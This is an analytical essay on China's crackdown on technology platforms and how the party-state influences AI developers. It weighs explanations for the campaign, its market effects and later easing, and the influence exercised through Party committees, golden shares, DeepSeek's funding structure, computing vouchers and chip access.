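**Personal rule by Xi.** If Xi's own likes and dislikes drove the campaign, a company's treatment should have depended on its founder's standing with him. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma (no relation to Jack Ma), reportedly submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature over a decade, and some commentators regard such proposals as gestures of loyalty. Tencent paid far smaller fines than Alibaba, which fits this explanation, but SAMR was penalising different conduct under a much lower legal maximum. SAMR also blocked a merger Tencent wanted and ended its exclusive music rights. The evidence that Xi was personally involved is strongest for Ant,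 where he reportedly gave a direct order. No such report has emerged for the fines on Alibaba and Meituan.

If factional rivalry drove the campaign, companies whose investors had ties to Xi's rivals should have suffered more than similar companies without such ties. There is no public evidence that they did. The 34 platforms that SAMR summoned in April 2021 had many different owners. Relatives of senior leaders had invested in Alibaba by 2014, and for years such investors, if anything, offered protection. The China Story mentions, as typical speculation, one academic's conviction that Tencent got into trouble for promoting news about Li Keqiang.

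Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette, two China specialists whom Zhang quotes, argue that the campaign gave officials a chance "to demonstrate their loyalty and competence" before the Party congress of October 2022, at which Xi won a third term. This theory fits the agencies' eagerness, but if it were right, the pressure should have lasted until the congress, and the leaders began to ease it about half a year earlier.

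Gray and Wang argue that the platforms' social and economic power conflicts with China's ideological commitment to a social order managed by the state. If this conflict drove the campaign, we would expect the authorities to also restrict services that can sway or mobilise the public, even those that cheat no one. They did so in the 2022 algorithm rules, which require such services to register and to favour "mainstream" values. But the CAC had already required security assessments of similar services in 2018, when the leaders were still lenient in other respects. The Party's fear of private influence over opinion is lasting, so it explains the content rules better than it explains the sudden change in late 2020.

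**Common prosperity** is Xi's programme for a more equal distribution of wealth. If it was the main aim, low-paid workers should have gained money or legal protection. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang says a desire to combat inequality connects many apparently random policies since 2020. Technology companies did put large sums into charity and social projects, and regulators pressed platforms to lower the fees they charged merchants. But regulators took little enforcement action on behalf of delivery riders and drivers, and the biggest fines went to the state. Inequality had also been wide for decades, so it can't explain the timing by itself.

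**Rivalry with the United States.** If this theory is right, the authorities should have treated companies differently depending on where they listed and what they made. The data security cases fit, since all three companies that the CAC put under review in July 2021 had just sold shares in New York. An economist quoted in South China Morning Post's *China targets monopolies in warning to keep big capital in check* also saw the Politburo's phrase as a push towards basic research. Ant's case is evidence against the theory. China had created the STAR Market to bring technology companies home, and the securities regulator had approved Ant's application unusually fast, partly because American officials were threatening to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges. If competition with the United States had come first, the authorities would have had less reason to stop Ant's listing in Shanghai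 and Hong Kong than any other.

One explanation is that the campaign was ordinary regulation. If so, officials should have prepared the rules long before Ma's speech and copied some of them from abroad. This prediction holds up best. Drafting of the privacy law began in 2018. The law borrows many concepts from its European counterpart, and the competition rules for large platforms borrow many from the EU's Digital Markets Act. The China Story argues that foreign commentators prefer stories of political intrigue to dull policy documents. It also finds little evidence of coordination between the agencies, which is hard to reconcile with a single plan directed by Xi.

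But ordinary regulation doesn't explain the campaign's speed or severity. Large competition cases can take years, and courts can reject them, as an American judge did with two cases against Facebook in June 2021. Chinese officials had prepared many of the rules in advance, but they didn't fully enforce the law against the largest platforms until the leaders stopped protecting those companies. Zhang's model explains both that delay and the agencies' zeal afterwards. The leaders decided when the lenient period would end, and Xi very probably approved that decision. The agencies seem to have chosen most of the later targets and penalties, within limits set by the leaders.

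## Why the pressure eased, and what remained in force

China's leaders ended the lenient period in late 2020 and began to change course about sixteen months later, while share prices were collapsing. If the campaign caused the collapse, the platforms had some protection that did not depend on lobbying, because hurting them also hurt the economy. The retreat is weaker evidence of the companies' strength if the collapse had mostly other causes.

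### The fall in share prices

Estimates of the lost market value depend on the dates and companies chosen. The introduction to Zhang's interview in The Strategist puts it at more than $1 trillion. The National (2022) reported more than $1.5 trillion by February 2022, and *China Scrambles for Firmer Economic Policy Ground* (Levine and Li, 2022) gives $2.1 trillion for the year to mid-March. *Regulating big tech in China* (Zhao) reports that an index of Chinese internet companies fell by 52.2% between 17 February 2021 and 15 March 2022.

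These totals include the effects of everything else that happened in the same months. To isolate the effect of one piece of news, economists use an event study, which compares a share's return over a few days with the return expected from the wider market's movements. Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025), in *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga*, found that Alibaba's shares fell 8% to 18% more than expected when SAMR opened its investigation, and did up to 9% better than expected when it fined the company. They attribute the gain to relief among investors who had feared something worse. Zhao found the same pattern in China but not abroad. American platforms' shares barely moved when European or American authorities opened cases against them, and fell only once the outcome was known. Investors in Chinese companies seem to assume that a company will almost certainly lose once a case is opened.

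Over the whole investigation, Alibaba's shares performed 17% to 25% worse than expected. The fine was only 1.8% of that loss, which implies a loss of about $154 billion. But JD.com, which had complained about Alibaba's conduct and stood to gain from the case, lost 17% to 20% on the same measure. Much of Alibaba's loss may therefore reflect investors' fear for the whole industry, or bad news unrelated to SAMR.

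Investors had other bad news too. Crippa, Kalyanpur and Newman (2025) found that the Trump administration's actions against Tencent also lowered the share prices of other Chinese companies. Fortune (2022) reported that by March 2022 investors feared further lockdowns in China's big cities and American sanctions over its ties with Russia. The Federal Reserve was also about to raise interest rates, which lowers technology share prices everywhere because it makes distant profits worth less today. The crackdown probably explains a good part of the losses in 2021, but a smaller part of the crash in March 2022, when an index of large Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong fell by 24% in two weeks.

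### How many start-ups disappeared?

The founder of IT Juzi, a database of start-ups, disputes the use of its data to show that the number of companies founded in China fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The Financial Times reported those figures in September 2024, Jason Ma (2024) repeated them in *China's startup scene is dead as investors pull out*, and they are still widely quoted. Xu (2024), in *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year*, quotes the founder's explanation that the database includes only selected companies and is slow to add new ones. Such a database will nearly always undercount companies founded in the latest years.

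Another data company told Xu that about 10 million companies were formed in 2023, up from 6.8 million in 2018. Most of those were presumably ordinary small businesses, so this figure doesn't help much either. The number of companies that received private equity investment is more useful. It fell by 36% over the same five years, to 12,666, which is a serious decline but far smaller than 98%.

Investment funds had even more trouble raising money. Yuan funds raised nearly $125 billion in 2017 and about $5.4 billion in the first eight months or so of 2024. Dollar fundraising fell from $17.3 billion in 2022 to less than $1 billion. The timing doesn't match the crackdown well, though, because yuan fundraising peaked three years before Ant's listing collapsed and dollar fundraising peaked more than a year into the campaign. Groenewegen-Lau, in *DeepSeek’s success masks China’s weakening innovation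 model*, attributes the decline to a combination of the crackdown, weak growth and the American technology and trade war.

Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, come closest to separating these causes. They compared 41 industries where the big platforms had been heavily involved with 127 where they had not, before and after SAMR issued its platform guidelines in February 2021. The pandemic and interest rates affected both groups, so a gap that opened between them afterward points to regulation. Monthly investments in the 41 industries fell by 22.66% relative to the others, and the entry of new companies fell by 17.37%. For example, if investments had dropped by 10% in the other industries, they would have dropped by about 30% in these 41.

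The method works only if nothing else hit the exposed industries especially hard after February 2021, and American pressure on Chinese internet companies may have done so. Some of the money may also have moved to manufacturing and energy technology, which the state was encouraging investors to back. Xu reports that the share of funding rounds in those two fields tripled between 2018 and 2023. Even so, the result is awkward for SAMR, because regulators usually restrain large companies partly to make room for small ones.

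### Liu He's committee and the Politburo

The first signs of a retreat came at the economic conference of December 2021, where leaders dropped their earlier emphasis on redistribution. But not every ministry changed course. On 18 February 2022 the government issued new guidelines in which it asked delivery platforms to lower the fees they charged restaurants, and Meituan's shares fell by as much as 18% in less than an hour.

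Liu He called an urgent meeting of the State Council's financial stability committee on 16 March. According to Xinhua's *State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (2022), the committee wanted agencies to finish the "rectification" of large platforms as soon as possible, by transparent and predictable means. It also ordered them to coordinate in advance with the financial regulators on any policy that would significantly affect the capital market, and threatened to hold officials accountable. The People's Bank of China (2022) promised the same day to complete its part quickly. An index of technology shares in Hong Kong rose about 20% that afternoon.

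The order to coordinate suggests that Liu thought agencies had been moving markets without consulting one another. It restricted the agencies but not the top leaders. In his newsletter, Sinocism, Bishop said he expected the regulations to stay and officials to carry them out better, and he didn't see the statement as a retreat.

The Politburo followed on 29 April, at a meeting chaired by Xi. Xinhua's *The Political Bureau of the CCP Central Committee Convenes (April 2022)* (2022) records a promise to complete the rectification, move to "regularized supervision" and introduce specific measures to support platforms. Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Tencent, Other Chinese Internet Giants Soar as Gov’t Pledges Support* reports that Alibaba's shares closed up 15.7% and Tencent's 11.1%. At the same meeting, the Politburo kept the zero-Covid policy, although lockdowns were badly damaging the economy. Xi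 was closely identified with zero-Covid, and he could soften the treatment of platforms without abandoning it.

The authorities did relax some restrictions. In April they ended a nine-month freeze on licences for new video games, and in May Liu publicly backed platform companies again in a speech (translated in DigiChina's *Liu He*). But new rules kept coming. Eight days after the Politburo meeting, regulators banned minors from sending virtual gifts on livestreaming sites, which MERICS's *Digital industry + Hong Kong's new Chief Executive + Economic downward spiral* took as proof that laissez-faire would not return. In June, while leaders were reassuring investors, the legislature expanded SAMR's powers by amending the Anti-Monopoly Law. The amendment raised the maximum fine for an unreported merger from 500,000 yuan to 5 million, and to 10% of annual sales if the deal could harm competition.

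In July 2023, less than two weeks after the final fines on Ant and Tencent, the Central Committee and the State Council published joint measures for private companies. The Chinese text forbids officials to use registrations, annual inspections or similar procedures to keep private companies out of a market. Pekingnology's *New Top Document Promoting China's Private Economy* called the measures an "unmistakable effort to shore up the confidence" of private business. The measures were policy guidance, so companies could not enforce them in court.

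### The draft games rules of December 2023

Five months later, despite the new caution, the National Press and Publication Administration published draft rules for video games. The agency licenses games and answers to the Party's propaganda department. Its draft, published on Friday 22 December 2023, would have banned rewards for logging in every day or for a first payment, and required games to limit how much players could spend. Tencent's shares fell about 12% that day, and those of NetEase, its main Chinese competitor in games, fell about 25%.

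The agency promised the next day to study the objections, and on Monday it announced licences for about a hundred new games. On 2 January 2024 Reuters reported, citing several sources, that the authorities had removed Feng Shixin, the propaganda department official in charge of publishing. The draft disappeared from the agency's website later that month, after the comment period ended, and the agency never formally explained why.

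Under Liu's order of March 2022, the agency should have consulted the financial regulators first. At the annual economic conference, less than two weeks before the draft came out, the leaders had also told officials to check non-economic policies for their effect on the economy. Either the agency skipped these checks or the officials who carried them out badly misjudged how investors would react.

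If Reuters was right about Feng, the correction came from more senior Party officials rather than from the agency itself, because only they could have removed him. It isn't known whether Xi took part. Tencent and NetEase may have complained in private, but they had little need to, because investors showed their opposition within hours by selling.

The same agency's 2021 rule limiting minors to three hours of online games in a normal week stayed in force. Officials had presented it as protection for children, in line with Xi's own concerns. The investors' protest worked against the draft on spending, but the leaders had little stake in that rule, and nobody senior seems to have defended it.

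### Ma and Liang at Xi's symposium

Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February 2025. It was the first such meeting since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, presided, and Premier Li Qiang also attended, according to Xinhua's *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025).

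The six entrepreneurs who spoke ran Huawei, the carmaker BYD, a chip designer, the robot maker Unitree, the electronics company Xiaomi and the farming group New Hope. None came from the platforms that regulators had penalised in 2021. Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended, but Global Times' *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* doesn't list them among the speakers.

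RIETI, a Japanese research institute, took Ma's presence as a sign that the government had moved from strict regulation to support, and Liang's as a sign that AI had become central to national strategy. Both inferences from the guest list are reasonable. Ma's invitation also showed that Xi's approval still mattered to an entrepreneur's public standing, more than four years after Ma's speech in Shanghai. At the meeting, Xi told the private sector that it "must unify thinking and action" with the Party's positions, in Nye and Sun's translation.

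### What the 2025 law requires of officials

The legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law on 30 April 2025, and it took effect on 20 May. Horsley (2025), in *China’s New Private Economy Promotion Law*, finds little in it that earlier laws didn't already require, but some of its 78 articles are more specific than those laws. Officials must give private companies equal access to state support (Article 12). They may not apply new laws or official documents retroactively (Article 45), or impose fees, fines or other costs without a legal basis (Article 61). If an agency treats a private company unlawfully, the officials responsible face personal penalties (Articles 71 to 73).

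The law was aimed mainly at local governments. The Diplomat (2025) cites a report that police from other provinces had arrested more than 10,000 entrepreneurs in Guangdong since 2023, often to raise money for cash-strapped local governments. The law bans this practice, Chen reports in *China’s new private sector law takes aim at ‘profit-driven’ enforcement*. The justice ministry promised investigations and spot checks, according to RTHK's *Private economy law 'to bring new growth momentum'* (2025).

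A company can sue over some violations. Article 61 repeats the wording of the Administrative Litigation Law, which already allowed lawsuits against unlawful fees and fines. But companies rarely sue regulators whose goodwill they need. Caixin's *China's New Law for Private Business Needs Judicial Teeth* (2025) argues that the standards are still unclear and that companies need the courts to issue interpretations of the law. Lawmakers also dropped a promising draft provision requiring governments to report regularly to the people's congresses on what they had done for private business.

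The law would have made little difference to the three main cases of the crackdown. Ant lost its listing because of a change in general policy, and the law offers compensation only where officials made a specific commitment to a company. Horsley's example of such a policy change is the government's 2021 order that private tutoring companies become non-profit, which cost them billions of dollars in value. Alibaba's fine had a clear legal basis. Didi could have cited Article 45 against the retroactive use of the privacy law, but it might not have found a court to hear the case.

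Article 2 of the law places all work on the private economy under the Party's leadership, so the law gives companies no basis for resisting a decision by the leaders. The law will probably help a factory owner facing police from another province more than it helps Alibaba.

### The price wars of 2025 and 2026

Regulators had already resumed action against the platforms by then. In November 2024 the CAC opened a three-month campaign against abuses of recommendation algorithms, one day after Li Qiang promised platform companies more support. Zuo's *Support or regulate?* quotes an economist as saying that officials feared strict regulation would go to extremes but couldn't ignore the problems.

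In the summer of 2025, Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan competed for the fast-delivery market. Caixin's *China's Tech Price Wars Demand a Smarter Referee* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Taobao committed 50 billion yuan to subsidies and that Meituan responded with free orders. SAMR summoned the platforms twice and told them to stop destructive price wars.

Officials call such competition "involution", because the competitors all spend more without gaining anything. Since October 2025 regulators have worked from a list of 49 banned practices, starting with hotels and restaurants. On 23 March 2026 Beijing's market regulator and other city departments summoned 12 platforms, including JD.com, Meituan and the travel site Ctrip, and made their findings public. One platform had used pricing software to take control of hotels' prices. Another had signed a restaurant up for discounts so deep that the restaurant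 received 1.25 yuan for an 18-yuan plate of dumplings, according to Caixin's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026).

The complaint had partly reversed since 2021, when SAMR punished Alibaba for restricting competition. Officials now objected that the platforms competed too hard and made small merchants pay for it. But SAMR had summoned the platforms together before, in April 2021.

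### Does policy follow confidence?

The Carnegie Endowment offers a general explanation for these swings. In its account, China's leaders loosen their control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong, and economic growth pushes them in the same direction. It divides AI policy since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | Economic growth | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Policy |
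|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | About 6.5% a year | Still catching up | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Largely level with the United States | Strict control of platforms and algorithms |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Looser rules |
| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Weak | At the frontier, after DeepSeek | Mixed so far |

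The Carnegie paper argues that growth and technological confidence moved together until 2025, and that policy is now harder to predict because they no longer do. Its own description of the first period doesn't fit this claim. Growth was strong then, China's leaders thought the country was behind in AI, and regulation was light, so technological confidence must have mattered more than growth.

ChatGPT may explain why regulators softened the generative AI rules in 2023, but it does not explain why the pressure on platforms began to ease in 2022. Liu He and the Politburo moved to ease it seven or eight months before ChatGPT appeared, when, by Carnegie's account, the leaders were still confident about Chinese AI. They did so because markets were falling and growth was slowing.

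A weak economy led officials to ease pressure on the platforms in 2022, but it also led them to restrict the platforms' price war in 2025. Constant discounting lowers profits and wages, and China was already struggling with falling prices. Economic worry seems to influence when officials act, but whether they loosen or tighten control depends on whether they see the companies as harmed by the slowdown or as contributing to it.

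### Bargaining power or a power held back

The pressure may have eased because the companies had become too important to punish. They employ many people, investors judge China by their share prices, and the country's leaders need them for AI. The withdrawal of the games rules supports this explanation, as does the softening of the AI rules after companies lobbied for changes.

But a company that wins a bargain usually gets something lasting, and the platforms got very little that was. The CAC can still review a foreign listing, Ant's lending still falls under the stricter capital rules, and SAMR can impose larger fines than before. Since Didi's listing, no company is known to have openly defied a major regulator. Nye and Sun argue that companies now adjust to the leaders' priorities before anyone tells them to. They cite Alibaba, which announced 380 billion yuan of investment in cloud computing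 and AI a week after Xi's symposium. Alibaba also had good commercial reasons to invest, since its cloud revenue was soon growing by 34% a year.

The second reading, that the leaders kept their power over the companies but eased their use of it, therefore fits the evidence better. The crackdown did make that power harder to use, because investors who remember 2021 now sell at the first sign of a new campaign. In The Strategist's interview, Zhang attributes this to investors not trusting the legal system to let companies resist the government. The companies' legal weakness thus gives them some protection as long as the leaders care about the market's reaction, though in 2021 the leaders let prices fall for most of the year before changing course.

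## Party committees, shareholdings and state resources inside AI companies

Investors now sell at the first sign of a new campaign, so publicly penalizing a technology company alarms the market. The party-state can also influence companies through Party members on their staff, the shares it owns, and its say in who gets cheap computing power and government contracts. Officials can use all of these without publishing a decision.

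### The Party secretary at Alibaba

The smallest Party unit in a company is a branch, which usually has three to fifty members. A company with more than about a hundred members can have a Party committee, the highest level of Party organisation in a business. *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (Johnson, 2023) describes how these units grew at Alibaba. The first branch dates from 2000, a year after the company's founding. By 2018 Alibaba had 7,000 Party members, more than 200 branches and three committees, and membership later passed 16,000.

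The people on these committees are employees, often senior ones. Like all Party members, they have sworn to carry out the Party's decisions and keep its secrets. The Party's discipline commission can detain and investigate them outside the court system. This gives the Party power over them that it does not have over colleagues who are not members.

Alibaba's Party secretary was Shao Xiaofeng, a former police investigator from Hangzhou who joined the company in 2005 and became Jack Ma's special assistant a year later. Johnson's account of the job relies mostly on an essay that Shao published in 2018 in a magazine run by the Central Committee's General Office. Shao claimed a role in Alibaba's strategic decisions and risk management, and described convening the Alibaba Partnership, the body that appoints most of the company's directors. According to the essay, Party members held most of the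 key management posts.

Johnson concludes that Alibaba is "effectively state-controlled", with a Party committee that controls strategy and influences smaller decisions but doesn't micromanage technology or sales. Johnson found much less about Ant, whose committee Shao described as parallel to Alibaba's. One deputy secretary had run government affairs, and in 2018 the chief compliance officer also headed a Party branch in Beijing. The usual work of such committees seems to be government relations, compliance and personnel.

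The Party's chain of command can also differ from the company's. An Alibaba software subsidiary in Beijing belongs to the group in Hangzhou, but its Party committee answers to a Party body in Beijing. According to Johnson, that body controls appointments to the subsidiary's leadership and evaluates its performance.

The evidence for control of strategy is weaker than Johnson's conclusion suggests. Shao was writing for Party officials and had an incentive to make the job sound important. Johnson concedes that Shao may have exaggerated and that no one can independently verify many of the study's sources.

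The crackdown is hard to reconcile with the theory that the Party controls companies from inside. Shao was still Alibaba's Party secretary in November 2019, when the company had been forcing merchants off rival sites for more than four years. If the Party had controlled Alibaba's strategy, SAMR would hardly have needed to raid the company a year later. Ant also had a Party committee, yet the scale of its lending surprised regulators in 2020. Either the committees didn't know what the business was doing or they didn't pass it on. A company can also influence the Party through its secretary, because a secretary with a long career there and a reported fortune of $2.4 billion has good reason to defend it.

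The newer AI companies may be harder to reach through Party discipline. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) uses a February 2025 list of 52 leading people in Chinese AI. Seven were Party members, and most of those seven were officials or laboratory directors. Only one was a chief executive. A founder who isn't a member has taken no oath to the Party, though Party members on the staff can still report what they see.

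### A 1% share with a seat on the board

A special management share, or golden share, is a small state shareholding, often about 1%, that carries a board seat or a say over certain decisions. An ordinary investor with 1% of a large company would have almost no influence, so the share's value comes from these added rights.

The best-documented example is at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, and also develops large AI models. In April 2021, the same month Alibaba was fined, a state company registered a 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing, now called Beijing Douyin Information Service. Johnson traces the stake to the CAC, the state broadcaster and the agency that oversees state-owned enterprises. The CAC chose one of its own officials, Wu Shugang, as a director.

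The Financial Times examined the subsidiary's charter and, according to Johnson's summary, found that Wu has a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the use of profits, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. Wu can also appoint the editor-in-chief and the chair of a content safety committee. The share therefore lets the CAC see the board's business and direct part of it. It may also give the CAC more power over content than any fine would.

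TikTok's chief executive told American senators in a letter that the subsidiary had to accept the shareholder to get a news licence for its Chinese apps. If so, the state's leverage came from the licence, and the share made that leverage permanent. The subsidiary has no stake in TikTok, according to the same letter. Much less is publicly known about any state shares in units of Alibaba or Tencent, so one cannot assume that they carry the same rights.

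These rights suit a news and video business. The right to choose an editor-in-chief gives its holder little control over which models an AI laboratory trains, but a say over investment plans could matter a great deal, because a frontier AI developer's largest decisions are about how much computing power to buy.

### Who owns the AI developers

WireScreen, a data firm, uses Chinese corporate filings to trace each shareholder back to its ultimate owners, and calls the stake it calculates for them a "look-through" interest. If a city owns 20% of an investment fund that owns 10% of an AI company, the city has a 2% look-through interest in the company and would get roughly 2% of any profit. But the fund is the registered shareholder, so the fund's manager casts the vote.

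On 6 August 2026, WireScreen traced the owners of five independent developers. The fifth, StepFun, has state investors from Shanghai but was rebuilding its share register after a change of legal form. The other four looked like this:

| Company | Founder's or founders' interest | Government bodies' interest | What is known about votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 0.28% | The founder controls nearly all of them |
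| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1% | No government body is a direct shareholder |
| MiniMax | 22.7% | No figure | The founder had 72.1% when the company listed in January 2026 |
| Zhipu | 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | The founders' group of eight shareholders acts together |

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has 13 direct shareholders, none of them a government body. But WireScreen found 18 government bodies with indirect stakes, held through investment funds. The national pension fund had the largest, at 7.4%, followed by the Shenzhen finance bureau with 2.7%. The city of Yangzhou had 1%, and some district offices had about 0.1% each.

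The investors who hold this 18.1% have different interests, so their combined stake is not a single block of state power. A pension fund wants returns, and Yangzhou's government has no obvious reason to agree with Shenzhen's about how Moonshot should train its models. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) reports that more than thirty provincial governments back rival AI companies, often against Beijing's national priorities. A founder funded by several levels of government may have more freedom than one funded by a single ministry.

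WireScreen's figures have limits, most of which the firm states itself. They cover only the Chinese operating company, except for MiniMax, where they cover the whole listed group. Many of these groups have had a parent company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, where foreign investors and founders hold shares that Chinese filings don't record. Reports of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from about 15% to 36%, and neither company has confirmed a figure. WireScreen calculated the look-through percentages itself, and they describe a single day, which for DeepSeek fell between two very large share sales.

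### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek with money from a hedge fund until 2026, when the company first took outside investment. Reports differ on who invested and on what terms, mostly because they were written at different times.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as complete | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Amount | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
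| Value of the company afterwards | About 330 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, battery maker CATL 5 billion | Tencent and CATL, 10 billion each |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| Liang's interest afterwards | 81.6% | 67.42% |

TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists the contribution of a state-backed national AI fund as 1 billion yuan, a twentieth of what Liang personally put in. In early June, Lin had written that the fund was about to lead the round.

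The national AI fund got better terms than the other investors, according to Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*. The others had to invest through a partnership that Liang managed, got no votes in DeepSeek and couldn't sell for five years. The fund bought shares in DeepSeek itself, kept its votes and could sell at any time. The Information, a technology news site, reported these terms, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify them. The company register supports part of the report. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), a Chinese report on the July filing, names only two new shareholders, the partnership and the fund, and puts the fund's stake at about 0.28%.

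The second round used a second partnership. Zheng (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports that its 31 new partners have no votes in DeepSeek either. Tencent has no say, although it contributed nearly a tenth of the money. A small company, 99% owned by Liang, manages both partnerships. It has only 0.0001% of the capital in the second one, but under this kind of structure the manager decides how to vote the shares.

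Liang's interest fell because DeepSeek issued new shares. Its registered capital rose from 16.447 million yuan to 19.919 million, which shrinks every existing holding by the same proportion:

81.6% × 16.447 ÷ 19.919 = 67.4%

That matches the figure of 67.42% in IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). So WireScreen's August figure and the November one agree.

DeepSeek hasn't confirmed how much it raised, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), but the reported sums also fit the register. Tencent's 10 billion yuan made up 9.5653% of the second partnership, which implies a total of about 104.5 billion, 1 billion short of the reported 105.5 billion. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, summarising The Information's account, reports that the national AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan. The new shares also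 exceed the second partnership's holding by about 0.16% of DeepSeek, roughly what 1 billion yuan would have bought. The fund therefore probably bought shares directly again, which would bring its stake to about 0.4%.

The state fund can't outvote Liang on anything with a stake of that size, but it did get terms that Tencent couldn't. The other state investors did no better than Tencent. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, among the second-round investors. These institutions put up 27% of the money and got somewhat less than 5% of the company, nearly all of it without votes.

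DeepSeek was in a position to be strict with investors. Yang Xiaoxiao (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reports that it vetted them, turned at least one away and gave them little information about itself. It would not negotiate with those who asked for better terms. One state investor stayed out because its own rules didn't allow it to join such a partnership, and Liang's terms stayed as they were.

Ownership therefore gives the state little power over DeepSeek for now, but that could change if the company goes public. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026) relays reports that DeepSeek plans to apply for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market by the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027. Ant's planned listing on the same market was stopped two days before trading was due to begin, even though Ma controlled Ant's votes as firmly as Liang controls DeepSeek's.

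### Computing power, contracts and chips

An AI developer needs computing power more than it needs state shareholders. American export controls have made the best chips scarce in China, so whoever allocates computing power can help or harm a developer without changing its ownership.

The central government directs part of the supply of computing power through a project called Eastern Data, Western Compute, which sends computing work to state-directed facilities. The industry ministry is also connecting computing centres into a national network. Cities subsidise the rent of computing power with vouchers. A company applies to use a computing centre, and if the city finds that its project is in a favoured field, the voucher covers part of the bill. Nye and Sun report that Shanghai announced 6 billion yuan of computing vouchers in July 2025, which could cover up to the full rent for some companies.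 It offered another 3 billion for the use of models and 1 billion for data. In March 2025 Shenzhen gave nearly 200 million yuan to more than 40 companies, capped at 10 million yuan each.

These sums can decide whether a young company trains a model at all. A company that a city turns down has not been penalized and has nothing to appeal. The vouchers are small for a frontier developer. DeepSeek's hedge fund spent about 1.2 billion yuan on roughly 10,000 advanced chips in 2019 and 2021. Shenzhen's largest grant would buy about 80 chips at that price. DeepSeek's second funding round raised more than ten times what Shanghai set aside for all three kinds of voucher.

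Government contracts matter more to the large companies. Johnson reports that Alibaba had partnerships with more than thirty provincial-level governments for digital services. Nye and Sun attribute much of the recent growth in Alibaba's cloud business to state-affiliated customers, though the growth figures they cite don't separate those customers from private ones. A government that buys Alibaba's cloud services provides steady income and can move the contract to a competitor when it expires. Losing the contract would hurt Alibaba, but the company also has private customers, and its managers said in late 2025 that they couldn't install servers fast enough to meet demand.

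Access to chips is probably the strongest of these means of control. According to Lin, the authorities have blocked Chinese companies from buying advanced American chips that they could legally have obtained, to move demand to Huawei. A developer that can't get permission to buy Nvidia's chips has to rewrite much of its software for Huawei's Ascend chips, hope that Huawei can supply enough of them, and train later than a developer that gets permission. Using this power also slows the companies that the state wants to catch up with American ones.

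Developers have adapted to different degrees. According to Nye and Sun, Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek gave Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, early access to its V4 model so they could prepare for it. But Zhidongxi relays a claim that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips was rising. If that is right, DeepSeek still expected to pay for those chips in the autumn of 2026, despite the pressure to use Huawei's.

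### Do companies align before anyone tells them to?

Nye and Sun see this dependence as the main reason companies now follow the leaders' priorities without being told to, which they call "proactive alignment". In their account, an aligned company puts the Party's priorities first and expects profit to follow, while an ordinary cautious company pursues profit and treats the Party's wishes as a limit. They regard newer companies such as DeepSeek as aligned from the start.

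The claim is hard to test because a Chinese company that invests in AI may please both Xi and its shareholders. Cases where Xi and the shareholders want different things would be better evidence.

Alibaba's three-year plan to invest 380 billion yuan isn't such a case. A company can hardly prepare a plan of that size in the week after Xi's symposium, so the meeting more likely affected the date and wording of the announcement than the amount. Such a gesture is called *biaotai* in Chinese, a public declaration of where one stands. But Alibaba did invest about 120 billion yuan in the year to September 2025, close to the plan's yearly average, and it still had more orders than its servers could handle, so a company with no political worries would have expanded too.

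DeepSeek took no outside capital for its first three years. Nye and Sun see this as alignment with China's leaders, because it kept foreign venture investors out of a technology the leaders wanted under Chinese control. Lin writes that DeepSeek avoided outside and state money to protect its global ambitions from Beijing. Liang's choice is consistent with both accounts, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

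The same problem affects their argument about open-weight models. DeepSeek released its models under a very permissive licence more than a year before the government promised support for open-source AI in its March 2026 work report. Nye and Sun conclude that DeepSeek anticipated the policy, but the government may equally have adopted an approach that DeepSeek had already made successful. Lin gives a commercial reason for releasing open models. Chinese developers are short of computing power and face brutal competition at home, and free models win them users around the world. Unless Nye and Sun can specify in advance which choices would count as unaligned, almost any successful company will seem to have anticipated the state.

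The United States restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025, which is enough to explain its move to Huawei. The company had to find Chinese chips whether or not Beijing wanted it to.

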